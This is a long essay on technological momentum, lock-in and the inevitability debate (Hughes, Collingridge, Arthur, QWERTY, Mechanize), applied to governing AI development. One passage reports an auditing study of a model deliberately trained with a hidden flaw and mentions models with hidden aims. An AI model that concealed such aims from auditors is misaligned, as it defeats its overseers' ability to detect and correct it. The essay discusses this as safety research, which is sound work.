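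BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* dates the company's high-pressure production of ammonia to 1913, methanol to 1923 and petrol from coal to 1927. The idea behind the petrol came from outside the company. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist in Hanover, had patented a way of combining coal with hydrogen under pressure (hydrogenation). *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) reports that Bergius had not investigated different catalysts, the substances that speed up a reaction, and did everything in one step. He got relatively little petrol, and it was poor. BASF's staff at Leuna, who already knew how to do this kind of work, fixed these faults in 1925 and 1926.

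By then BASF was becoming part of IG Farben, a giant merger of German chemical companies. Heinrich Bütefisch, a manager at Leuna, later told Allied interrogators that the works first made 300,000 tons a year and eventually made 500,000, according to a report by BIOS, a British intelligence committee. But oil became very cheap around 1930, and drivers had no reason to pay more for petrol made from coal. A higher tariff helped IG Farben for a time. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* reports that in April 1930 the duty on imported oil rose from 77.40 to 129 marks a ton.

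The future looked uncertain in the summer of 1932, according to an account in the record of IG Farben's post-war trial, which the Mazal Library reproduces. The tariff was unpopular with motorists, who wanted lower duties, and some people blamed Leuna for the price of petrol. The Nazi press was attacking the programme too. The same record shows that Bütefisch and a colleague went to see Hitler that year, and he assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support synthetic fuel. In December 1933, with Hitler in power, the government guaranteed IG Farben both a price and a volume of sales.

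Hughes thought momentum helped explain the agreement. IG Farben had spent enormous sums on the process, and its engineers had built their careers on high-pressure chemistry, so its managers looked for a government that would keep the work going. But this explains only why the company sought support, not why the government gave it. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis* says that the industry might have collapsed without its special relationship with the Nazis, who wanted fuel that an enemy blockade couldn't cut off. If the government had cared only about cheap petrol, the same plants, skills and careers might not have been enough to sustain the industry.

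More plants followed, and the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits coal hydrogenation with keeping Germany fighting in the Second World War. Allied bombers wrecked much of the industry in 1944. After the war the occupying powers restricted synthetic fuel, and cheap imported oil removed the reason to revive it in West Germany. Some plants in East Germany, with less access to foreign oil, carried on for years. Both Germanies inherited the same skills, so the difference suggests that the industry's survival depended less on know-how than on a government willing to pay extra.

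### Whether momentum explains anything

Critics can fairly object that "momentum" explains nothing if the only evidence of it is that people can't change the system. The Society Pages also objects that "momentum implies movement" when the result is often paralysis. It quotes a software engineer who was slowed down because everything he wanted to write had to build on Windows or other existing products. Programmers call this a legacy problem. The word therefore covers two rather different conditions, since IG Farben's managers kept finding new uses for high-pressure chemistry while this engineer could hardly make progress.

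Technical systems can also lose momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's phases of growth to include the three later stages in its title. A theory in which resistance to change only increases can't explain why nuclear power has entered decline in several countries.

Researchers can avoid the circle by measuring a system's momentum before anyone tries to change it. Three measurements would go a long way:

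- Capital life is the number of years before the equipment wears out. A system with five-year equipment can change completely in five years without scrapping anything, while one with forty-year equipment can't.
- Switching cost is what it would take to change now. In the power station example it was 2 pence a unit for the rest of the old station's life, and a real estimate would add retraining and any interruption to the service.
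- The dependent share is the proportion of users who would suffer serious harm if the service stopped for, say, a month. This is usually much smaller than the proportion who use it.

If momentum is a real cause, systems that score high on it should change more slowly than systems that score low, once people have agreed to change them.

### Collingridge's control dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the control dilemma, which explains why people usually don't redirect a technology while it is young and has little momentum. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people have invested in the technology or come to depend on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, planners in 1900 could have kept cars out of towns cheaply,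 but they had no way of knowing what a town full of cars would be like.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, because people make these decisions in real ignorance. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control, keeping other options open, and limiting the harm from mistakes. For example, a town unsure whether to close a street to cars can block it with flower tubs for a summer. If shops lose customers, the council can take the tubs away, but it can't remove a bypass so easily.

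Keeping a technology reversible costs money, though, because someone has to maintain the unused alternative, and large permanent installations are often cheaper to run. Small units aren't always easier to change, either. London's small power stations were expensive, and they were so numerous and varied that changing them took an Act of Parliament.

People sometimes fail to redirect a technology early even when its dangers are known. Public-health experts warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, when few cars used it, but most countries took more than half a century to ban it. Those who could have acted early had the information but lacked the will or the power. Countries that adopt a technology later can also learn from those that went first, and *Momentum* recommends that developing countries study the West's mistakes with cars and other large systems before committing themselves. This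 advice is of little use to those developing the most advanced AI, because they have nobody ahead of them to learn from.

### A moving limit on scale

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could withdraw. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a government should regulate a technology that can't be withdrawn. They assume that people learn about a technology both by doing, since expanding it reveals its effects, and by waiting, since some effects take time to appear. Expanding a dangerous technology risks making it permanent, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

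Their model makes these assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. Expanding it helps society if it is good and harms society if it is bad.
- Its scale can rise or stay the same but can never fall.
- One company chooses the scale. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is keener to take risks than society is, because it feels less of the harm or captures more of the gains.
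- The regulator can tax or forbid any scale at any time. It doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what the company wants, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result in the worst case.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives that result. The regulator limits the technology to the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and raises the limit as time passes and good news arrives. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and decides for itself how far to expand.

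An example with invented numbers shows why a limit helps. A technology has a 60% chance of being good and can be used for two years. At full scale, society gains 10 a year if it is good and loses 10 a year if it is bad. The smallest trial that reveals which it is takes a year at a tenth of full scale.

| What happens in the first year | Society expects | The company expects |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 4 | 8 |
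| Trial at a tenth of full scale | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The company in the table bears only half of any harm, so it prefers to go straight to full scale. Society would do better with a trial, because bad results would then leave it stuck with only a tenth of the harm. Limiting the company to a tenth of full scale in the first year, and lifting the limit if the results are good, gives society its 5.8.

The company may know more than the regulator, which can only help society. Because the company is more eager to expand than society is, it will stay below the limit only when it sees a good reason to, and society would then want it to hold back too. If the company in the example knew from the start whether the technology was good, it would not launch a bad one, and society's expected benefit would rise to 6.6.

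Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, no other rule offers the same guarantee without giving the regulator a reason to abandon it later. For example, taxing growth below the limit as an extra precaution could make the company stop too early, and the regulator would then do better to drop the tax. Their results still hold if a bad technology can become good as people find remedies, as long as remedies are no easier to find at a larger scale. In that case, slowing down allows time for safety research as well as for learning.

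The model assumes that expansion is completely irreversible, a stronger claim than any Hughes made. If people in the example could withdraw the technology after a bad first year, going to full scale at once would be worth 8 to society, more than the trial. The case for a limit therefore depends on how hard withdrawal really is and on there being only one company. With several companies or countries, a limit on one may let another overtake it, and the problems of trust and enforcement return.

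For AI, "scale" could mean the computing power used in training, the number of users or the abilities of the model, and these don't always rise together. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 pause letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work.

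### How much momentum AI has

By the first measure, capital life, AI has a lot of equipment, but it doesn't last very long. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend 77% more on buildings and equipment than the $410 billion of the year before. Not all of this is for AI, but much of it pays for data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, ranked Colossus 2, built by Musk's xAI, as the largest data centre operating in September 2026. Its power capacity was about 946 megawatts, roughly two and a half times the combined capacity of the 70 London power stations in Hughes's comparison.

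The buildings and power lines may last for decades, but companies usually write off the computers over five or six years. If companies stopped buying chips tomorrow, most of those in use today would be worn out or obsolete by the early 2030s. Chips have short lives compared with power stations, but spending has grown so fast that many are nearly new, and their owners will want several more years of use from them.

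Chips are also less tied to one purpose than most industrial equipment. The same chip can train a model that people can monitor or one they can't, and can run safety tests on either. Investment in chips therefore makes it harder to abandon AI but does much less to prevent a change in its design.

Switching cost is harder to estimate, but revenue gives some idea of how much the companies would lose by slowing down. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from 6 billion dollars in 2024 to over 20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios put it near 70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic had passed 65 billion by the end of July. If these figures are right, the two companies together were earning about 135 billion a year, while four of the largest technology companies planned to spend 725 billion. Much of that spending only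 makes sense if demand for AI keeps growing, although the four have other businesses and aren't necessarily losing money.

*Building on Momentum* returns to the physics definition of momentum as mass times velocity. The figures for AI mostly show high velocity rather than large mass. A slowdown would hurt the shareholders and lenders who paid for growth long before it hurt anyone who relies on a chatbot, and these investors can lobby against it.

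The share of firms that depend on AI is probably still small. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the proportion of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with over a billion dollars in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. A firm that sees no effect on its profits could probably manage without AI for now. When Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026, researchers could have measured dependence better than any survey of use by asking its customers how much work stopped.

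AI also has few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Fortune reported that it took in 89 billion dollars from data centres in the three months to late July 2026. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. To limit the growth of computing power, a government would need to control a few factories, whereas to reduce the number of cars it would have to deal with millions of drivers. Limiting chips would slow AI down but would not make it safer unless the government also decided what people could use the chips for.

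Only a handful of companies lead AI development, and they can stop training a new model without switching off the old ones. Anthropic could delay its next model by six weeks and keep selling its current ones, whereas a power company that shut down its generators for six weeks to improve them would leave its customers without electricity. So even if hospitals and banks come to rely on AI completely, their dependence will make it much harder to withdraw a model they already use than to delay or redesign the next one.

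## Increasing returns: what it costs to switch to a safer path

AI companies could redesign their next models, but often they won't have another design worth switching to, because nearly everyone has been improving the established one. Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt or develop it. Increasing returns can lead to lock-in, in which a technology stays dominant because of its lead, even when an alternative would serve as well or better.

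Lock-in can outlast all the original equipment. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. No track or wagon from the early nineteenth century is still in service, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use the gauge that George Stephenson knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured a wider one. But new track and wagons have to fit the equipment already in use, and a new line is more useful if its trains can run on neighbouring lines. Capital life, one of the measures of momentum, would therefore badly underestimate how long a gauge lasts.

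### Arthur's model

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how an early lead can decide which of two technologies wins. In his model people arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half of them (R-types) naturally prefer A and half (S-types) prefer B, but they arrive in random order and also care how many people have chosen each technology before them. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the payoffs:

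| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type, who prefers A | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-type, who prefers B | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters. aR, bR, aS and bS are what each technology is worth to someone who adopts it first, and r and s are what each earlier adoption adds to that value.

An R-type switches from A to B once B's lead is greater than (aR − bR)/r. If R-types prefer A by 2 units and each earlier adoption adds 0.1, they switch when B is more than 20 adoptions ahead. From then on both types choose B, so its lead can only grow. If S-types prefer B just as strongly, A wins in the same way once it is more than 20 adoptions ahead.

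Until then the lead moves up and down at random, as in a coin-tossing game. With these numbers, one technology locks in after a little over 400 adopters on average, and it doesn't have to be better than the other. Each starts with an even chance of locking in, but if A gets 10 ahead, its chance rises to about three in four.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the model, mentions hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. If both technologies have diminishing returns, new adopters turn to whichever has fallen too far behind, and the two end up sharing the market.

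### The price of a late start

Arthur thought that real lock-in usually happens when people adopt a technology that suits their conditions, and the conditions then change. Suppose everyone now prefers A by 2 units, perhaps because they have learned that B is dangerous, but B is 50 adopters ahead. That lead is worth 5 units, so newcomers still choose B, by a margin of 3. A subsidy of 2.9 units for choosing A would not change their choice, and the subsidy needed increases as B's lead grows.

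A subsidy slightly above 3 works, and the government can lower it by 0.1 for each person who takes it. After 30 people and about 47 units of spending, newcomers will choose A without a subsidy. If the government waits until B leads by 100, the subsidy has to start above 8 and go to 80 people, which costs about 324 units in total. Doubling the lead makes the switch about seven times as expensive, because the government has to pay more people and pay each of them more.

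Arthur therefore advised governments that clearly favour one technology to support it from the outset. He also admitted that they often can't tell which technology would turn out better, and that exploring many of them is expensive. This is close to Collingridge's control dilemma, since switching is cheapest before anyone knows whether it's worth doing. Keeping both technologies in use is even harder for a government, because a small subsidy won't revive the losing technology and a large one may drive out the winning one.

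In the model, returns never stop increasing, whereas real technologies may reach a point where another user adds nothing, and then two can coexist. The model's adopters also consider only what a technology is worth today. If they instead try to guess what others will buy, lock-in can come sooner, since a technology may win simply because everybody expected it to.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the standard English keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee. The type bars of his writing machine jammed when struck in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error until the bars jammed less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, but by the start of the 1880s America had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors built typewriters that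 had no type bars and so couldn't jam in this way. Some of these had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell more than 70% of English words.

David thought these keyboards lost because of touch typing, which instructors developed for Remington's machine in the late 1880s. A touch typist needs a keyboard with the layout she has memorized. Each new QWERTY typist gave offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each new machine gave beginners a reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn a layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

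A good keyboard could have become entrenched in the same way. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that QWERTY was a bad one. The experiments used a layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932, and retraining typists on it supposedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Their *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason, describes the flaws in a Navy study of the two keyboards. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who received more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut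 the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. An expert on office machines later reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, had run the experiment himself.

A more careful study for an American government agency in the 1950s gave the opposite result. Ten typists who switched to a Dvorak keyboard needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

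These findings refute the ten-day claim, but much of David's history still holds. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about typing instruction, and that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY about 10% behind the alternatives. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) cites smaller speed gains of 2.3% to 6.2% for Dvorak's layout. It also concludes that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem in 1873. If so, QWERTY fits what Arthur considered the usual case, in which a choice is sensible when it is made but persists after the reason for it is gone.

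Even a better keyboard may not be worth switching to. If a typist spends 100 hours retraining and becomes 5% faster, she has to type for 2,000 hours to make up the time. At two hours every working day, that takes about four years. Computer users can now change their layout in software, and few have chosen Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak has no real advantage, but people would behave the same way if it had a small advantage that took four years to make up for the retraining.

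### What counts as a mistake

Critics of lock-in theory ask why nobody makes money by rescuing people from an inferior technology. Puffert reports an example from Arthur in which everyone has the same tastes, and each technology's value depends on how many people have already adopted it:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

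The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had chosen it instead.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied that someone who owned B would sell it below cost at first and charge more later. In this example, the owner would have to give the first buyer a discount of just over 6 and each later buyer slightly less. After 20 buyers, and discounts totalling about 63, people would choose B without a discount. Once 90 people had bought it, the owner could charge up to 21 more than the price of A and soon recover the discounts. If nobody can profit from getting people to switch, they argued, switching probably costs more than it would gain, so the supposedly inferior technology is the best that anyone can have.

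But someone must own B and know how good it will become. Puffert objects that nobody could have known this in the cases that interest historians. Safer ways of building AI may also lack an owner who can profit from them. Researchers publish many of these methods for anyone to use, and many of the people an accident would harm are not customers.

Britain's coal wagons come closer to a proven mistake. Puffert cites research by Scott, who estimated that replacing the small, old wagons with large, modern ones would have saved about 56% of railway operating costs, a return to society of about 24%. But the railways would have gained little until most of the wagons had been replaced, and collieries and other firms owned many of them. Regulations also required the railways to carry those wagons or compensate their owners. The small wagons stayed in use until after the Second World War, when the government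 nationalised both the railways and the mines and so solved what had largely been a coordination problem. Scott did not ask, however, whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the regulations and ownership earlier.

Nuclear reactors are harder to judge. Puffert reports Cowan's argument that the dominant design, which uses ordinary water, came from submarines. During the Cold War, the American government rushed it into civilian use to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, and engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice. Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with as much development. Arthur suggested the same about steam cars, which lost to petrol after one or two temporarily superior petrol models appeared in the late 1890s. Both may be right, but nobody can compare a mature technology with what a neglected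 one would have become. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a safer kind of AI would have worked just as well.

### Where researchers go

Technologies in Arthur's model improve as people adopt them. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) instead let researchers choose what to improve. Their model economy makes a single final product from clean and dirty inputs, such as renewable and fossil-fuel energy. In each period, every scientist chooses to work in either the clean or the dirty sector. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and profits from a one-period patent.

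Two forces influence her choice. The larger sector offers more customers for an invention, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the market size effect. The scarcer input fetches a higher price, which draws research toward the sector that is behind. The elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers swap one input for the other, determines which force is stronger. With an elasticity of 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input raises the ratio of clean to dirty input that buyers use by about 3%. When the inputs are close substitutes, the market size effect is stronger and scientists choose whichever sector already leads. If that is the dirty sector, the economy heads for environmental disaster even if no scientist wants it to.

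Close substitution also makes the problem easier to solve. A government can tax the dirty input and subsidise clean research until the clean technology is ahead. Scientists then choose it for profit, and the policy can end. If the clean and dirty inputs are weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If they are complements, so that people need more of one to make use of the other, only an end to economic growth prevents the disaster.

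Delay makes the transition longer. Suppose dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, and whichever sector has the scientists improves by 10% a year. If all the scientists move to clean research now, clean machines catch up in a little over seven years. If the government waits five years, dirty machines become 3.2 times as good as clean ones, and catching up then takes more than twelve years. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend using a carbon tax mainly to reduce current pollution and a subsidy to redirect research, because a tax large enough to do both would do needless economic damage.

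Aghion and four co-authors tested the theory on cars in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They sorted several decades of patents from 80 countries into clean inventions (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) and dirty ones (internal combustion engines). Fuel taxes differ between countries and companies depend on different markets, so the researchers could compare how each company's patenting responded to the fuel prices it faced.

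Companies that faced 10% higher fuel prices filed roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to keep patenting whichever kind of technology, clean or dirty, they already had many patents in, and they responded to what other inventors around them were doing. This supports the two main parts of the theory, that researchers build on what they already have and that prices can still change what they work on. Patents are an imperfect measure, though, since a company can patent an electric motor and never sell an electric car.

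### Whether AI fits the theory

Luck played a large part in AI's history. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. By the 1980s, researchers had many of the ideas behind deep neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at the necessary arithmetic. Hooker recounts that one image-recognition project in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores, and that a year later researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

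Manufacturers now design chips specifically for neural networks, so the chips and the method reinforce each other, much as typists and keyboards did. A safer neural network can use the same chips, but a fundamentally different kind of AI would have to compete on hardware designed for neural networks.

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the text of papers in a large online archive to look for the effects on research. It found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential. It concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and included less work on AI's effects on society.

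This seems to have continued. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. If company research is still less varied than academic research, the field has probably narrowed further, though a count of models doesn't measure the variety of ideas. Narrowing also doesn't prove lock-in, because researchers may have abandoned other methods that were worse, just as typists may have ignored Dvorak's keyboard because it offered them little.

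Whether a temporary policy could redirect AI depends on what people mean by a safer path. A model whose reasoning people can follow could do the same job for the same customer as one whose reasoning they can't, so the two are close substitutes. If the first is slightly worse today, a few years of subsidised research might be enough to make customers prefer it.

Tests for dangerous behaviour complement the capabilities of AI models instead of replacing them, because nobody wants the tests without a model to test. In theory, that should help safety research, because a complement that falls behind becomes more valuable and attracts researchers. A bank that can't use a powerful model until it is reliable will pay for reliability, but only to reduce the risks the bank itself bears. It has little reason to pay for a test that protects strangers from a pandemic or a cyberattack, so a subsidy for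 such tests may have to be permanent.

The choice of tax matters too. A fuel tax favours electric cars because they don't burn petrol, but a tax on computing power, like a limit on chips, would only slow AI down. To favour safer AI designs, a measure has to raise the cost of riskier ones, for instance by making developers pay for the damage their models do or buy extra insurance for models that nobody can monitor.

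### Protective technologies first

Subsidies can also change the order in which technologies arrive, which is the aim of differential technological development. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, where he recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His examples included nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many countries could build weapons. He added that how much power people have over the order depends on who "we" are.

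Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, objected in 2023 that practical work on making AI models behave well speeds up AI development in general. Well-behaved models appeal more to customers, investors and governments, so companies get more money to build stronger ones. Training on human feedback, which Dafoe mentioned in his interview, is an example.

The objection is right about some safety work, but it doesn't rule out differential development, which depends on how much a project speeds up safeguards relative to dangerous capabilities. Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away and the safeguards against it are five years away. A project that brings the safeguards forward by 18 months and the capability forward by three months would put the safeguards in place three months before the capability arrives. Another project brings the safeguards forward by six months, but makes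 AI so much more profitable that the capability arrives a year sooner. The safeguards would then come 18 months too late instead of 12. Researchers can't calculate such figures in advance, but they can ask whether their work would help a company sell a more capable model. A method for finding hidden flaws in a finished model seems less likely to do so than one that makes models better at following instructions.

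Safety research is also such a small part of AI research that moving a few researchers into it can make a large difference. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research concerned safety. If 2 in every 100 AI researchers work on safety, moving another 2 into it doubles their number and reduces the number doing other AI research by about 2%. The amount of safety research would grow by less, because newcomers need training and the best problems may already have people working on them. The estimate also covers only published papers, and AI companies do a good deal of safety research that they never publish.

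AI models could do some of this work themselves. In 2025 Anthropic tested AI agents as auditors on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single agent found the cause in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Newer models may do considerably better. However, the researchers had the advantage of already knowing what was wrong, so they could tell at once whether an agent had found it.

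If AI speeds up all research equally, the dangerous capability still arrives before the safeguards. In the earlier example, halving every development time means the capability arrives in two years and the safeguards in two and a half, which shortens the unprotected period but doesn't remove it. The safeguards arrive first only if AI speeds up safety research more than 1.25 times as much as it speeds up the dangerous capability.

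The opposite may happen if AI makes the fastest progress on work that a computer can check. A program can confirm that code runs or that a model has solved more mathematics problems, but nobody has an equally simple way to confirm that a model has no hidden aims. A government or charity could therefore try to shift the balance by paying for collections of models with known flaws for AI auditors to practise on.

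## The claim that the same technologies arrive whatever anyone decides

Funding safeguards so that they arrive first makes sense only if people can change the order in which technologies arrive. The convergence claim is that they can't. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, make the boldest current version of this claim in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They write that whatever people choose now, humanity will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and will develop them by much the same methods. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its path.

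Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, several people often invent the next one at about the same time.
2. Civilisations that had no contact with each other developed similar technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent its development fail.
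4. AI that replaces workers will eventually offer a far greater advantage than AI that helps them.
5. AI will therefore take over virtually all jobs, and people can choose only whether to hasten this or leave it to others.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so Mechanize is recruiting people to build something that it says is coming anyway. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares Mechanize to the theologian John Calvin, who kept preaching even though he taught that God had already decided whom to save. The comparison doesn't refute the essay's argument, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can change the date, and they want full automation sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company whose AI is meant to help individuals stay useful. These interests are a reason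 to check both arguments carefully.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such simultaneous discoveries in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton also noticed that scholars had been independently recognising this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

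Some famous cases of simultaneous invention may not have been independent. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, one biographer of Bell thinks Gray had heard rumours of Bell's plans, while the journalist Seth Shulman thinks Bell had looked at Gray's drawings. If either is right, one man imitated the other.

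A list of examples also doesn't show how common simultaneous discovery is. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects attempts to measure it. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that somebody else reached the result first on about 2.5% of research projects. The figure for American patents is much lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from roughly that period.

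Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. Suppose the chance that somebody else makes the discovery stays the same every year:

| Chance each year | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 99% | Almost 100% |

At 2.5% a year, a discovery that one person abandons will probably still be missing after twenty years but will probably turn up within a century. The same rate therefore supports both the view that a technology will eventually arrive and the view that people have a lot of influence over when. The chance may change over time, and it varies between ideas. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. Advanced AI is such an idea, so the bottom row probably fits it better. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power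 needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. If one company had decided not to build such a model, another would probably have built something similar before long.

But the computing power was available because people had paid for it. Drago points out that Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but if people decide when the prerequisites exist, a technology that arrives "soon after" them has no fixed date.

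Sometimes the prerequisites for a technology exist for centuries before anyone builds it. Asterisk, a magazine, describes a project to map more than 1,550 technologies and the connections between them. Many of the connections are real constraints. Weather forecasting, for instance, needed the telegraph, because bad weather travelled faster than messengers. But blown glass is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older, while the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europeans had been building mechanical clocks for several decades, so the simpler device came after the more complicated one.

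Hall and Héroult also relied on the same chemistry and similar generators. Their case shows that the process would have been invented without either one of them, but not that people with a different science would have made aluminium in the same way, or at all. Testing that requires evidence from scientists who lost touch with one another.

The First World War separated scientists on the two sides for a few years. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85%. They also compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' topics grew further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed parts of probability theory that Americans had hardly touched. One Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet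 scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. People who stopped reading one another started to discover different things, though the separation didn't produce two unrelated kinds of mathematics, and Clancy doubts that the Soviet results transformed American work when they arrived.

### Civilisations that had no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society whose ancestors had lived apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigated fields, street grids, currency, the number zero, tax officials and standing armies.

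The list leaves out the differences. The Spanish had crossed an ocean, which no Aztec ship could do. The order of invention also differed between the continents, which counts against a theory that predicts roughly the same order. Mesopotamians were already casting copper when they began to write, whereas Mesoamericans wrote for centuries before they worked metal.

Drago also cites the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

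Both sides can cite the wheeled toys as evidence because "inevitable" has two meanings, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly distinguishes on his blog, The Technium. An invention may be bound to exist once, as a prototype (the weak sense), or it may be bound to come into wide use. Kelly thinks nearly everything that people can build is inevitable in the weak sense, including jetpacks and cats that glow in the dark, but that few inventions catch on. The wheel was invented on both sides of the Atlantic, but people on only one side used it to move goods.

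In *No True Scotland*, Maas collects more cases of premodern societies taking unusual paths. Pacific islanders made navigation charts from sticks. Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis, dominated its region without writing. Subsistence farmers in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, which Maas compares in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza. These cases count against the essay's claim that certain technologies and social structures must appear at certain stages. They also suggest that historians underestimate how much these paths varied, because wood and oral traditions leave fewer traces than stone.

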